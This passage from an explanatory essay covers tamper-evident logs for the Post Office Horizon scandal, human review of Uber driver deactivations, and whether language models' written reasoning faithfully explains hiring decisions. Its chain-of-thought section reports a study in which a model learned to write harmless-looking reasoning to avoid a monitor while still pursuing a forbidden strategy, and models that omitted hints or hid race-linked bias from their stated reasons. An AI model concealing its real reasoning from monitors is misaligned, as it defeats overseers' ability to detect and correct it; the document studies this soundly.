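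A less demanding option is to give the rule and the random number to an independent auditor in confidence. The auditor can check them against the published commitment and rerun the decision. This requires people to trust the auditor, but it works for a model of any size, as long as the model gives the same result each time.

### What these devices would have caught

Horizon had neither device in this form, so any test of them against its failures is hypothetical. The comparison below assumes that someone outside the Post Office and Fujitsu held the latest hash, and that any proof had to start from the logged entries.

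| Failure | Hash chain | Proof that the committed program ran |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu staff change or delete an old transaction | Exposes it | Exposes it if the accounts no longer follow from the log |
| Fujitsu staff add a transaction in the subpostmaster's name | Preserves it as genuine | Accepts it as genuine |
| A new computer overwrites message 661 | Exposes it | Exposes it only if the original message is in the log |
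| Half of a cancelled currency order stays in the accounts | Preserves the error | Confirms that the program ran as written |
| Withdrawn stamps return to the accounts | Preserves the error | Confirms that the program ran as written |
| A sale never reaches the log | Preserves the gap | Cannot detect the gap |

The chain would have revealed that message 661 had been overwritten, even without an outside copy of the hash. The original message 662 would have contained the hash of the original 661, which would not have matched the hash of the replacement.

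Added transactions are harder to catch, because a chain accepts any new entry at its end. Each entry would also need a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If only the branch held its key, Fujitsu's staff would have had to sign repairs in their own names. But Fujitsu also wrote the software on the branch's computer, and that software could have signed false entries automatically. The key would therefore have to be kept in a device outside Fujitsu's control.

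A proof that the program ran as written would have been counterproductive in the currency case, because the program was faulty and prosecutors could have presented a valid proof as evidence that the £204.59 was missing. It would be better to prove that the accounts obey a rule, such as "cancelling an order cancels every part of it". The 2017 failure would then have produced no valid proof. As in Arkansas, the check has to start from the official rule, not the vendor's program. But somebody has to think of the right rule in advance.

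The rule may also be unfair. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent it. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for shortfalls they could not investigate, and this practice would have passed any test of whether staff followed it consistently.

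Finding missing or wrong entries requires comparing the log with an independent source. National Lottery terminals in branches ran on a separate computer system, which did not send sales to Horizon electronically until 2012. The Post Office issued corrections worth about £4.5 million for lottery transactions in 2011, and less than £1 million in 2012, when it introduced an automatic feed. Corrections had already fallen from £22.8 million in 2007, so the feed does not explain the whole improvement, but it removed an obvious source of error.

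The subpostmaster was also an independent source. If Horizon had let her enter "I did not make this reversal" beside the disputed transaction, a hash chain would have preserved her denial and its date along with the Post Office's figure. A court could then have seen that she objected before anyone accused her, and Fujitsu could have searched for similar complaints from other branches.

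## Uber's driver deactivations: showing whether a human decided

Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber could lose access to its app, and the income they earned through it, without knowing whether anyone had looked at their case. A subpostmaster at least knew that people at the Post Office were pursuing her for the missing money.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for its conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled the complaints because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

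The fine is based mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains.

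The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automatic decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at roughly 46% of the legal maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover.

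Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares, were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). It also says that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Uber and the regulator therefore disagree about whether a person approved each permanent deactivation, which good records could settle.

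### What Uber could prove in 2023

Four drivers had already taken Uber to court in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that software called ERAF only detected suspicious behaviour, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Its internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*). Both had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. The first court accepted Uber's account of human review, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on this point in April 2023, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

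The appeal court decided that Uber had broken Article 22 in three of the four cases. Uber had described its procedure without explaining how its employees had influenced these particular decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had let the three drivers give their side. According to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the drivers' campaign group Worker Info Exchange, Uber had also not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge.

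WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then made a decision based on that conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

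The court found that Uber had not shown that the work of the employees in Kraków made a difference. It did not find that nobody there had opened the files. If the employees did weigh each case carefully, Uber lost because it lacked evidence that it could easily have kept.

The fourth driver also did not get information about the software's logic, because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. In a commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš objects that software may play a crucial part even when a person formally makes the decision. The court's reading also gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little, since a driver loses both protections if a court accepts that reviewer as genuine.

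### Two drivers with the same score

Suppose Uber's software flags two drivers for the same pattern of detours and gives both a fraud score of 0.91. A reviewer phones the first driver, checks his story about road closures against the map, and confirms the deactivation. For the second driver, the reviewer clicks "confirm" without opening the file.

The two cases differ only in what happened after the software finished, so no account of the software can distinguish them, however accurate it is. SHAP would produce the same explanation for both cases because its result depends only on the model and its inputs, and publishing ERAF's rules would not help. A decision trail can distinguish them if it records the answers to six questions.

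| Question | What the trail should hold | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked? | The reviewer's role, training and experience | A reviewer without the knowledge to judge the case |
| When? | Times of the flag, the suspension, the review and the final decision | A review that began after the driver had lost his income |
| At what? | The files the reviewer opened, and those available but unopened | A decision made from the score alone |
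| For how long? | Time spent on the case, and the number of cases in that shift | A workload that made real review impossible |
| With what power? | Whether the reviewer could reinstate the driver without a manager's approval | A reviewer who could only agree |
| How often did reviewers use that power? | The share of flags they overruled, for each type of suspicion | A team that almost never disagreed with the software |

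The first five answers concern one driver, but the last requires records of many cases. The timing of human review also matters. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said these decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being". A careful review two days after an automatic suspension would not meet her standard.

In a collective action, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets drivers' pay for each trip and allocates rides, according to a court document on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. Trips are too frequent for a person to review every fare beforehand, so keeping a record of each review is a realistic remedy for deactivations but not for pay.

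### Reviewing the whole process

The trail also has to cover more than the reviewer's own work. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) developed the idea of reviewability from English administrative law. When judges review a public body's decision, they usually ask whether the body reached it properly, not whether it was right. For example, an official must consider all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, and may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue that outsiders should be able to examine a company's whole process in a similar way, but they do not argue that private companies should meet the same legal standards.

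The case of Ghulam Qadir, a driver Uber deactivated in 2018, suggests what such records might need to hold. By his account, the app had cancelled a passenger's trip, she had given him cash instead, and Uber had misunderstood what happened. He tried to explain but could not get anyone to listen, even after involving his member of parliament, according to an article on the digital newsstand Magzter.

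A driver in a similar position might take a passenger to her destination after the app cancels the trip halfway, and accept cash from her. The software might then flag him for taking payment outside the app. Cobbe and colleagues divide an automated decision process into four stages, and each would leave records relevant to his case.

1. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the likely effects and buying in products or services. The records would show whether anyone had considered that the app might fail during a trip, and who had decided that suspension should come before review.
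2. Model building covers collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model. The records would show whether the past cases labelled "fraud" included drivers whom nobody had heard. They would also show how often the software had flagged innocent drivers in tests. Hand-written rules need testing too.
3. Decision-making covers putting the system into operation, using it and dealing with the consequences. The records would include the app's cancellation message, the flag, the files the reviewer opened, the driver's explanation and the notice that Uber sent him.
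4. Investigation covers audits and disclosure. The records would show whether anyone had checked a sample of deactivations, what they had found, and what Uber had given the driver when he asked for his data.

At the third stage, Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to record what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from written procedures. Uber had this difficulty in Amsterdam, where it relied on protocols that described what its employees were supposed to do.

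Recording all four stages also helps investigators assign blame correctly. If the records covered only the review, an investigator would probably fault the reviewer for ignoring the driver's story. The app's own records might show that it had wrongly cancelled 300 trips that evening, in which case Uber would need to check all 300 drivers. Cobbe and colleagues still advise against recording everything, partly because investigators may be unable to find what matters in a huge archive.

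### Following the data in and out

An earlier paper, *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019), focuses on the data passing between systems and organisations. Decision provenance is a record of the chain of inputs that led to a decision and of the decision's effects.

For the imagined driver, the chain would trace the fraud flag back to the cancelled trip, and from there to the message that cancelled it. If the passenger's phone sent that message by mistake, the chain would show where the error began. It would also record whom Uber had told about the accusation. Ropes & Gray report a drivers' union's claim that London operators must notify Transport for London, which licenses drivers, when they dismiss one. In an email quoted in the Amsterdam judgment, Uber also warned a driver that it might inform the police. Reinstating an account does not withdraw an accusation that has already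 reached a licensing body, so Uber would need this record to know who should receive a correction.

Singh and colleagues also suggest using these records to control a system while it runs. Uber could program its software to keep an account open until the trail contained a reviewer's decision. This would guarantee that every deactivation had an entry, but not that the reviewer had thought about the case.

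### Logging a rubber stamp

An employee who confirms 400 flags in an eight-hour shift spends an average of 72 seconds on each. The log might still show an authorised reviewer, the right files and a decision at the proper time in every case. A court that checked only whether those entries existed would mistake the reviews for careful work, leaving the company better off than if it had kept no log.

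Records of many cases make it easier to detect reviewers who approve the software's flags without really checking them, but only if someone compares the records with an independent check. Suppose reviewers overrule 10 of 2,000 flags, which may be reasonable if the software is nearly always right. If an outside team then investigates 200 of the flags, chosen at random, and finds 20 mistaken, about 200 of the 2,000 are probably mistaken, and the reviewers caught at most 10 of them, or about 5%. A company could run a similar test by adding invented cases with known answers to the reviewers' queue.

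These tests measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is harder to fake than effort. If a manager requires three minutes per case, an employee can leave each file open for three minutes without reading it.

In a single case, the most informative entry is probably the driver's explanation and the reviewer's answer to it. A reviewer who writes "the app did cancel this trip, but he took cash after six other cancellations that week" has engaged with the driver's story, unless software drafted the sentence. The Amsterdam court was right to give weight to contact with the driver, but in the fourth case it treated the fact that an interview had taken place as sufficient evidence. An interview cannot help a driver if the interviewer has no power to change the result.

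The objection is a good reason not to treat a complete log as proof of meaningful review, but a log is still worth keeping. Without one, the 72-second average and the missed mistakes would be much harder to discover.

### Watching the reviewers

A log that records how long each decision takes and how often each employee disagrees with the software also lets managers monitor them. Managers might pressure anyone who is slow or often sides with drivers, which would make the review worse. The employees in Kraków would then face the same kind of automated rating as the drivers. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records bring privacy and surveillance risks. They recommend keeping only what is relevant and proportionate, restricting access, and recording who consults the records.

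A driver can learn most of what he needs without the reviewer's name. The Amsterdam court was concerned with the employees' qualifications and knowledge, which Uber could document with a code linked to each reviewer's role and training record. Uber could store the names separately and reveal one only if a court needed the reviewer to testify. A regulator can judge the workload from figures for the whole team. Those figures may also protect employees, since they show when a company has allowed too little time for careful work.

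Codes give reviewers little protection against managers, who know who was on shift. The law or an agreement with employees would have to forbid managers from using the trail to rate individual reviewers, except when they suspect misconduct. With that limit, the case for keeping the records seems much stronger than the case against, because the driver may lose his livelihood.

### Britain's rules since February 2026

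Most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in Britain, which later replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these rules, in force since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers may make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

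The test resembles the one in Amsterdam, but a company that fails it faces milder consequences. The company may generally let software alone make a significant decision, without relying on one of Article 22's exceptions, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health information. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

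A British operator could therefore suspend a driver automatically and have an employee review the case only if the driver asks. The operator's decision trail would need to show when the driver asked and when someone with the power to reinstate him answered, because he earns nothing through the app while he waits.

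## Language models judging people: written reasoning as explanation and as log

If an Uber employee wrote down why she disbelieved a driver, her note would be some evidence that a person had considered his case. A language model, software that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time, can write such reasons for every decision at almost no cost. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models that chose which job applicants to interview, and checked whether the models' written reasons revealed bias by race or gender.

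A language model's chain of thought is the steps it writes out before its answer. This text looks like both alternatives to post-hoc explanation. The model gives reasons on the way to its answer, as a self-explaining system does, and an employer can store the text with a date as part of a decision trail. However, the text explains the decision only if the written steps produced the answer.

### The same résumé under two names

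Karvonen and Marks took about 110 real résumés from people in information technology and varied the names and pronouns on each to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They then asked a model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With short, simple prompts, the groups had nearly equal interview rates.

To make the task more realistic, the researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

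Asking for reasons did not reliably help. Given Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, but came back when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. (For that test the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

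A keyword search of the reasoning and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender. The researchers also examined the longer reasoning that Claude 4 Sonnet was trained to produce. In one setting, its interview rate was 10 or 11 points higher for Black and for female candidates. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, with no acknowledgment of either in its reasoning.

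One of these résumés described about 20 years of computing work, mostly in the military. The model recommended an interview when the name on the résumé was Tamika Williams, because "the core IT skills are transferable", but recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker, partly because of "primarily government/military experience".

A single pair is weak evidence, since a new name might change the decision in a borderline case for reasons unrelated to race or gender. The consistent direction of the gaps across many résumés is stronger evidence. The omission doesn't mean that the model invented its stated reasons, because the military background may have counted against Todd Baker. But an applicant in his position would read a plausible reason and could not learn that the same background had been acceptable under another name.

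A comparison of outcomes exposed the bias. A regulator could repeat the comparison if the employer had kept the résumé, the model version and the whole prompt, including the lines about the company, because those lines affected whether the bias appeared. These ordinary entries in a decision trail would be more useful for this purpose than the stored reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias by editing the models' internal calculations. At each stage, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers found the direction u along which these numbers differed, on average, between texts about Black and white people, and did the same for men and women. They then moved every input to the midpoint b along each direction:

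v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in four models whose internals are public. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a particular college's alumni group. This is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender caused the gaps. But the edit may have changed more than the bias, since one model's overall acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%, more than closing the gap required. An employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot make such an edit.

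The experiment did not include detailed job descriptions, and it compared only two races and two genders. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so the size and direction of the gaps may differ today.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Suppose a model rejects an applicant after writing, "All her experience is in the army. The job needs private-sector experience."

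| Requirement | Meaning | A sign of failure in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | Someone changes the first step to "None of her experience is in the army", and the model still rejects her |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | A recruiter's note in the file led to the rejection, and the model wrote reasons to fit |
| Completeness | The text includes every important cause | A different name reverses the decision, but the text does not mention her name |
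| Soundness | The steps meet the relevant standards, such as logic or law | The employer never required private-sector experience |

A chain of thought can meet these requirements without describing every internal calculation, as long as it covers the causes that mattered. Barez and colleagues are less clear about soundness. They accept that a model may reason badly, which would make an accurate account of its reasoning unsound, yet they list soundness among the properties that faithfulness requires. It seems better to treat soundness and faithfulness separately, since a rejected applicant would benefit greatly from a faithful account of an unlawful reason for the rejection.

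In the hiring experiment, the models' written reasoning was incomplete. Completeness is the hardest requirement to verify, because an investigator has to guess the missing cause before testing for it. Karvonen and Marks tested for the effects of race and gender, but the same models might also have responded to an applicant's age or home town.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

To test completeness, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues.

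In another test, James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. That training apparently helped, but DeepSeek-R1's rates of 39% and 59% in the two tests show how much the rate depends on the test. All these figures are for models from early 2025 or before, so they are a poor guide to how often current models leave out a hint.

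In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested whether an agent's written reasoning affects its answer by reversing the first step and letting the agent continue. The answer stayed almost the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but only 20% of mathematics questions. These results are weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning. The agent used GPT-4o, an older model, and the results appear to come from 30 reasoning chains, although the paper describes a set of 500 questions. The abstract also gives a highest rate of 77%, which does not match the category figures. A more serious problem is that the agent often noticed the false step and corrected it in its later text, and an unchanged answer in those cases is no evidence that its reasoning was unfaithful.

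The difference between mathematics and general knowledge is still plausible. A model can recall a fact it has learned without writing out steps, but in a long calculation the text can hold intermediate results that the model needs later. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model screening résumés can easily produce plausible reasons after it has decided. If so, written reasoning is less trustworthy for hiring than for a difficult proof.

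Even in arithmetic, a model's account of its method can be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches are likely to persist, because these models calculate many things in parallel while a chain of thought describes one step after another.

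Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and others rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor did not flag, and the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out the forbidden strategy. Likewise, if an employer trained a model by penalising every mention of race in its reasoning, the model might stop mentioning race but remain biased.

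Many researchers nevertheless rely on the text. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought, from April 2024 to June 2025, and used GPT-4o to classify their claims. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the text being a faithful account of the model's computation. Another 15.2% presented the text as an explanation but did not build on it. The papers that depended on it included 14 of 35 on medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous systems and 3 of 13 on law and finance. These groups are small, and the survey covers what researchers wrote, not what hospitals or banks use, but it does show that the mistake is common among people who build such systems.

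### Holding a model's owner to the stated reason

There is still a reasonable case for keeping the text. Barez and colleagues mention a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. This could happen, for example, if a model leaves out a hint but the steps it writes still affect the answer, which would make the text a partial explanation rather than a false one. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Even one omitted cause matters a great deal to a rejected applicant if that cause is race.

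Written reasoning can also help people monitor a system even when it is incomplete. If a model sometimes writes that it intends to cheat on a task, people who read its reasoning will catch some of the cheating, though they can't rule out cheating when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, propose treating a model's stated reasons like the explanations people give when they are held to account, since even reasons composed after a decision reveal what the model treats as a justification. Accountability means that someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a court, which questions them and passes judgment. The forum judges the explanation it hears because it cannot observe anyone's thoughts.

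Researchers trained three small models on rules that encouraged breaking norms of fairness. The models' justifications became more self-interested, and the researchers could trace the change to the training data. Instructions at the start of the prompt could suppress or bring out the same pattern, so an auditor would need those instructions as well as the models' stated reasons.

This approach works well when the stated reason can be challenged. Suppose an employer sends an applicant the model's text and stands by it. If the text gives his military background as the reason for rejecting him, he can point out that the advertisement did not exclude it, or that the employer interviewed other people with the same background. He can do this whether or not the model relied on that reason, but he still can't discover a cause that the text leaves out.

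Barez and colleagues consider the objection that people give unfaithful reasons too, and offer three replies. Courts and employers can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but users often don't check a model's chain of thought this way. Developers can train models, even by accident, to conceal what drives their answers. Researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a human mind.

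An employer should have to defend the reason its model gave, but a court should not accept that reason as evidence that race or gender played no part. Storing the reason in a tamper-evident log would prove only that nobody had rewritten it after it was logged.

### Which step caused the outcome

Many systems now do more than write an answer. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, calling tools such as databases or search engines along the way. An employer can log every step and still be unable to tell which one decided the result. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps. In terms of hiring (the labels are invented), the agent works as follows:

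1. It chooses a greeting for the applicant, which has no effect on the score.
2. It searches a large file and happens to find either a good reference (1) or a bad one (0), with equal chance.
3. It chooses a layout for its report, which also has no effect.
4. It runs a checking tool, whose verdict matches the reference nine times in ten and is the opposite otherwise.

The applicant's score is

score = ½ × reference + ½ × verdict.

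In one run the reference and the verdict are both 1, so the score is 1. Suppose an investigator has the full log but not the formula. Reading the log will not show which steps mattered, because an agent usually receives all the earlier text at every step and could have used any of it. The investigator therefore reruns the agent many times from each step and measures the average change in the score.

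| Step rerun | Later steps make new random choices | Later steps repeat their original random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 |
| Search | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Layout | −0.05 | 0 |
| Checking tool | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the first column of results, the greeting appears as important as the search. Rerunning the greeting also reruns the search, which finds a bad reference half the time, so the average score falls to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two steps get identical results in every run of this chain, so more reruns would not reveal a difference between them.

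In the second column, later steps repeat their original random choices, which fixes this problem. After a different greeting, the search still finds the same reference, and the greeting's effect is exactly zero.

Even this method fails in about one run in ten, when the checking tool gives a good reference a bad verdict or a bad reference a good one. If the tool reverses the verdict this way in every rerun, the score is ½ whether the search finds a good reference or a bad one, so the search appears to have no effect. If the investigator instead held the verdict fixed, rerunning the search would change the average score by 0.25. A measured effect of zero therefore does not prove that a step did nothing.

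The investigator also has to decide what "caused" means. Mahale applied two rules to 60 runs. The checking tool counted as the cause in every run under a rule from earlier work, which selects the last step with a measurable effect. The search counted as the cause in 52 runs under a rule that selects the step with the largest effect, with later random choices held fixed. Both answers are defensible, so an employer that names a cause should state which rule it used.

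### Why replay often fails

An operator can repeat a model's random choices only if they recorded how the software generated them and the computation itself is reproducible. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable next piece of text, does not guarantee reproducibility, although many people assume it does. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which sent the same request to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. The outputs were identical for the first 102 pieces of text and then began to diverge.

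The cause was the way servers process several requests together. The size of the group varies with demand and slightly changes the arithmetic, which can change which piece of text scores highest. Software that gives the same result for any group size made all 1,000 outputs identical. A different processor or software version can still make the outputs differ.

Tools raise further problems. A database may have changed since the decision, and an investigator cannot safely rerun a step that sends a rejection letter or closes an account. Mahale therefore proposes that a record should contain, among other things:

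- the order of the steps, with the input and output of each;
- a key from which the software can regenerate each random choice, whatever happened in earlier steps;
- the probabilities from which the model chose its text;
- the exact model, software and hardware;
- any outside information the agent read, and when it read it;
- which tools an investigator must not rerun.

Recording the keys adds almost no overhead if developers plan for it, but nobody can add them afterwards. The probabilities add the most overhead, and the estimates would still be possible without them, though less precise. Mahale wrote the list with the logging duty in the EU's AI Act in mind. It is a proposal derived from the mathematics, and no company has tried to meet it. Mahale also planned an experiment to test whether ordinary logs can be used to identify the steps that matter, but had no live system to run it on.

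An investigator who suspects bias may be able to test for it without exactly replaying the original decision. She can run the same résumé 1,000 times under each of two names and compare the interview rates. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the model treats the names differently. That is enough for a regulator to order a correction, but it doesn't show whether the name decided the original case, so the applicant may be unable to prove that he would otherwise have got an interview.

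### Keeping the rejected alternatives

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a record that, like the TRACE log for robots, keeps the options the system rejected. It also gives the rule that excluded each one and the ranking of the rest. In Chernov's example, a system choosing a program to summarise a regulated dataset records that it rejected one program because its trust level was too low and another because it would have processed the data in the wrong region.

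Chernov compared such records with the log of an ordinary checker, which receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it. Chernov used ten decisions about cloud software settings to test what an auditor could learn from each record alone.

| Auditor's question | Record with alternatives | Plain log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system accept the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
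| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor work out the decision again? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two is partly due to the choice of questions, since a checker that sees only one proposal has no alternatives to record. The check in the last row is also more limited than it seems, because the auditor can confirm that the system chose the highest-ranked option that passed the rules, but has to take the recorded rankings and rule results as given.

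In hiring, the alternatives are the other applicants. A plain log would show that the model rejected Todd Baker and what it wrote about him. A record of the whole round would also show whether it had recommended people with similar military careers, so a court could check whether the model had applied its stated reason consistently. The employer would have to protect the other applicants' privacy, perhaps by giving the full record only to the court.

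How faithful such a record is depends on the process that fills it. In Chernov's prototype, explicit rules excluded the options, so the recorded reason for each exclusion was the real one. If a language model compared 200 applicants and wrote a sentence about why it had rejected each, the employer would have 200 short chains of thought, each open to the same doubts as any other chain of thought.

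### A tree of questions

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, place the language model inside a self-explaining structure. Their Agentic Classification Tree is a decision tree in which each branching point is a yes-or-no question in ordinary language, such as whether a patient is coughing up blood. A language model reads the text and answers each question, and the answers determine the result. The program learns the questions from labelled examples:

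1. It starts with a neutral question, whether the example belongs to "the positive class", without revealing what that class is.
2. The language model answers the question for every example, which splits the examples into two groups.
3. The program measures how mixed each group is with the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group in class k. It averages the two results, weighted by group size.
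4. The language model compares the examples that the question sorted correctly with those it sorted wrongly, and describes what distinguishes them.
5. It uses this description to rewrite the question. After 5 to 20 rounds, the program keeps the question that produced the least mixed groups.
6. The program repeats the process within each group until the tree is two to four questions deep. Each final group predicts its most common class.

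Suppose half of 100 patients have tuberculosis, which gives an impurity of 0.5. A question splits them into two groups of 50, with tuberculosis in 80% of one and 20% of the other. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, so the question has reduced the impurity.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tasks. The first three methods use a language model, and their figures are averages over four small models. The last, RuleFit, instead builds rules from how prominently particular words appear in the text.

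| Task | Tree of questions | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought with selected examples | Word-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis from symptoms | 72.8 | 62.3 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| Spam emails | 99.0 | 89.4 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules | 93.4 | 84.5 | 90.4 | 96.8 |
| Bank customers about to leave | 65.2 | 49.8 | 54.1 | 63.0 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 75.2 |

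In the fairest comparison, with chain of thought that also had examples to learn from, the tree did clearly better on tuberculosis and bank customers and about equally well on film reviews. The word-based rules were better on average for the tuberculosis and safety rules tasks, but the tree beat them on all five tasks when it used GPT-4.1 mini, the best of the four models on most tasks. The word-based rules are also harder to read, because they consist of conditions such as the word "nasal" having a weight of at most 0.238. A typical prediction from the deepest tuberculosis trees took about three questions.

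The tree avoids one of the main objections to chain of thought because its result follows only from the recorded answers, as with the rule list for reoffending. But each answer still comes from an opaque model and, as Grari and colleagues acknowledge, may be inconsistent or wrong. Barez and colleagues discuss a more radical remedy, language models with far fewer internal connections, which makes their workings easier to trace. At present such models would have to be impractically large to match ordinary ones.

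Nobody has tested the tree on hiring, where the wording of the questions would matter a great deal. If the question were whether an applicant is "a strong candidate", the model could answer yes for Tamika Williams and no for Todd Baker, and the bias would pass through the answer, much as hidden information leaks through a named finding in a medical image. A question such as "Has this person managed a computer network?" would be less open to bias, and an employer could remove the name before asking it. If the model still answered wrongly, the applicant could point to the line in the résumé that proved the error.

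## A refused phone contract: European rights to explanation and duties to keep logs

A job applicant can point to the line in his résumé that disproves the reason for his rejection only if someone is required to tell him that reason. In the European Union, an important judgment on this duty came from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

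The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had told her little beyond a score and a statement that it gave "equal weighting" to certain facts about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B, and the ruling became final. D&B still told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court what D&B had to tell her (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

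The Vienna court had also noticed that the information D&B gave CK showed very good credit standing, even though the actual assessment had led the operator to refuse her a contract for €10 a month.

### What D&B has to tell her

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let CK understand which of her data D&B used. D&B must provide it even if its method is complicated.

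An expert appointed by the Vienna court had drawn up a more demanding list. D&B would have had to disclose:

- the personal data it used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it gave her for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different people get the same value.

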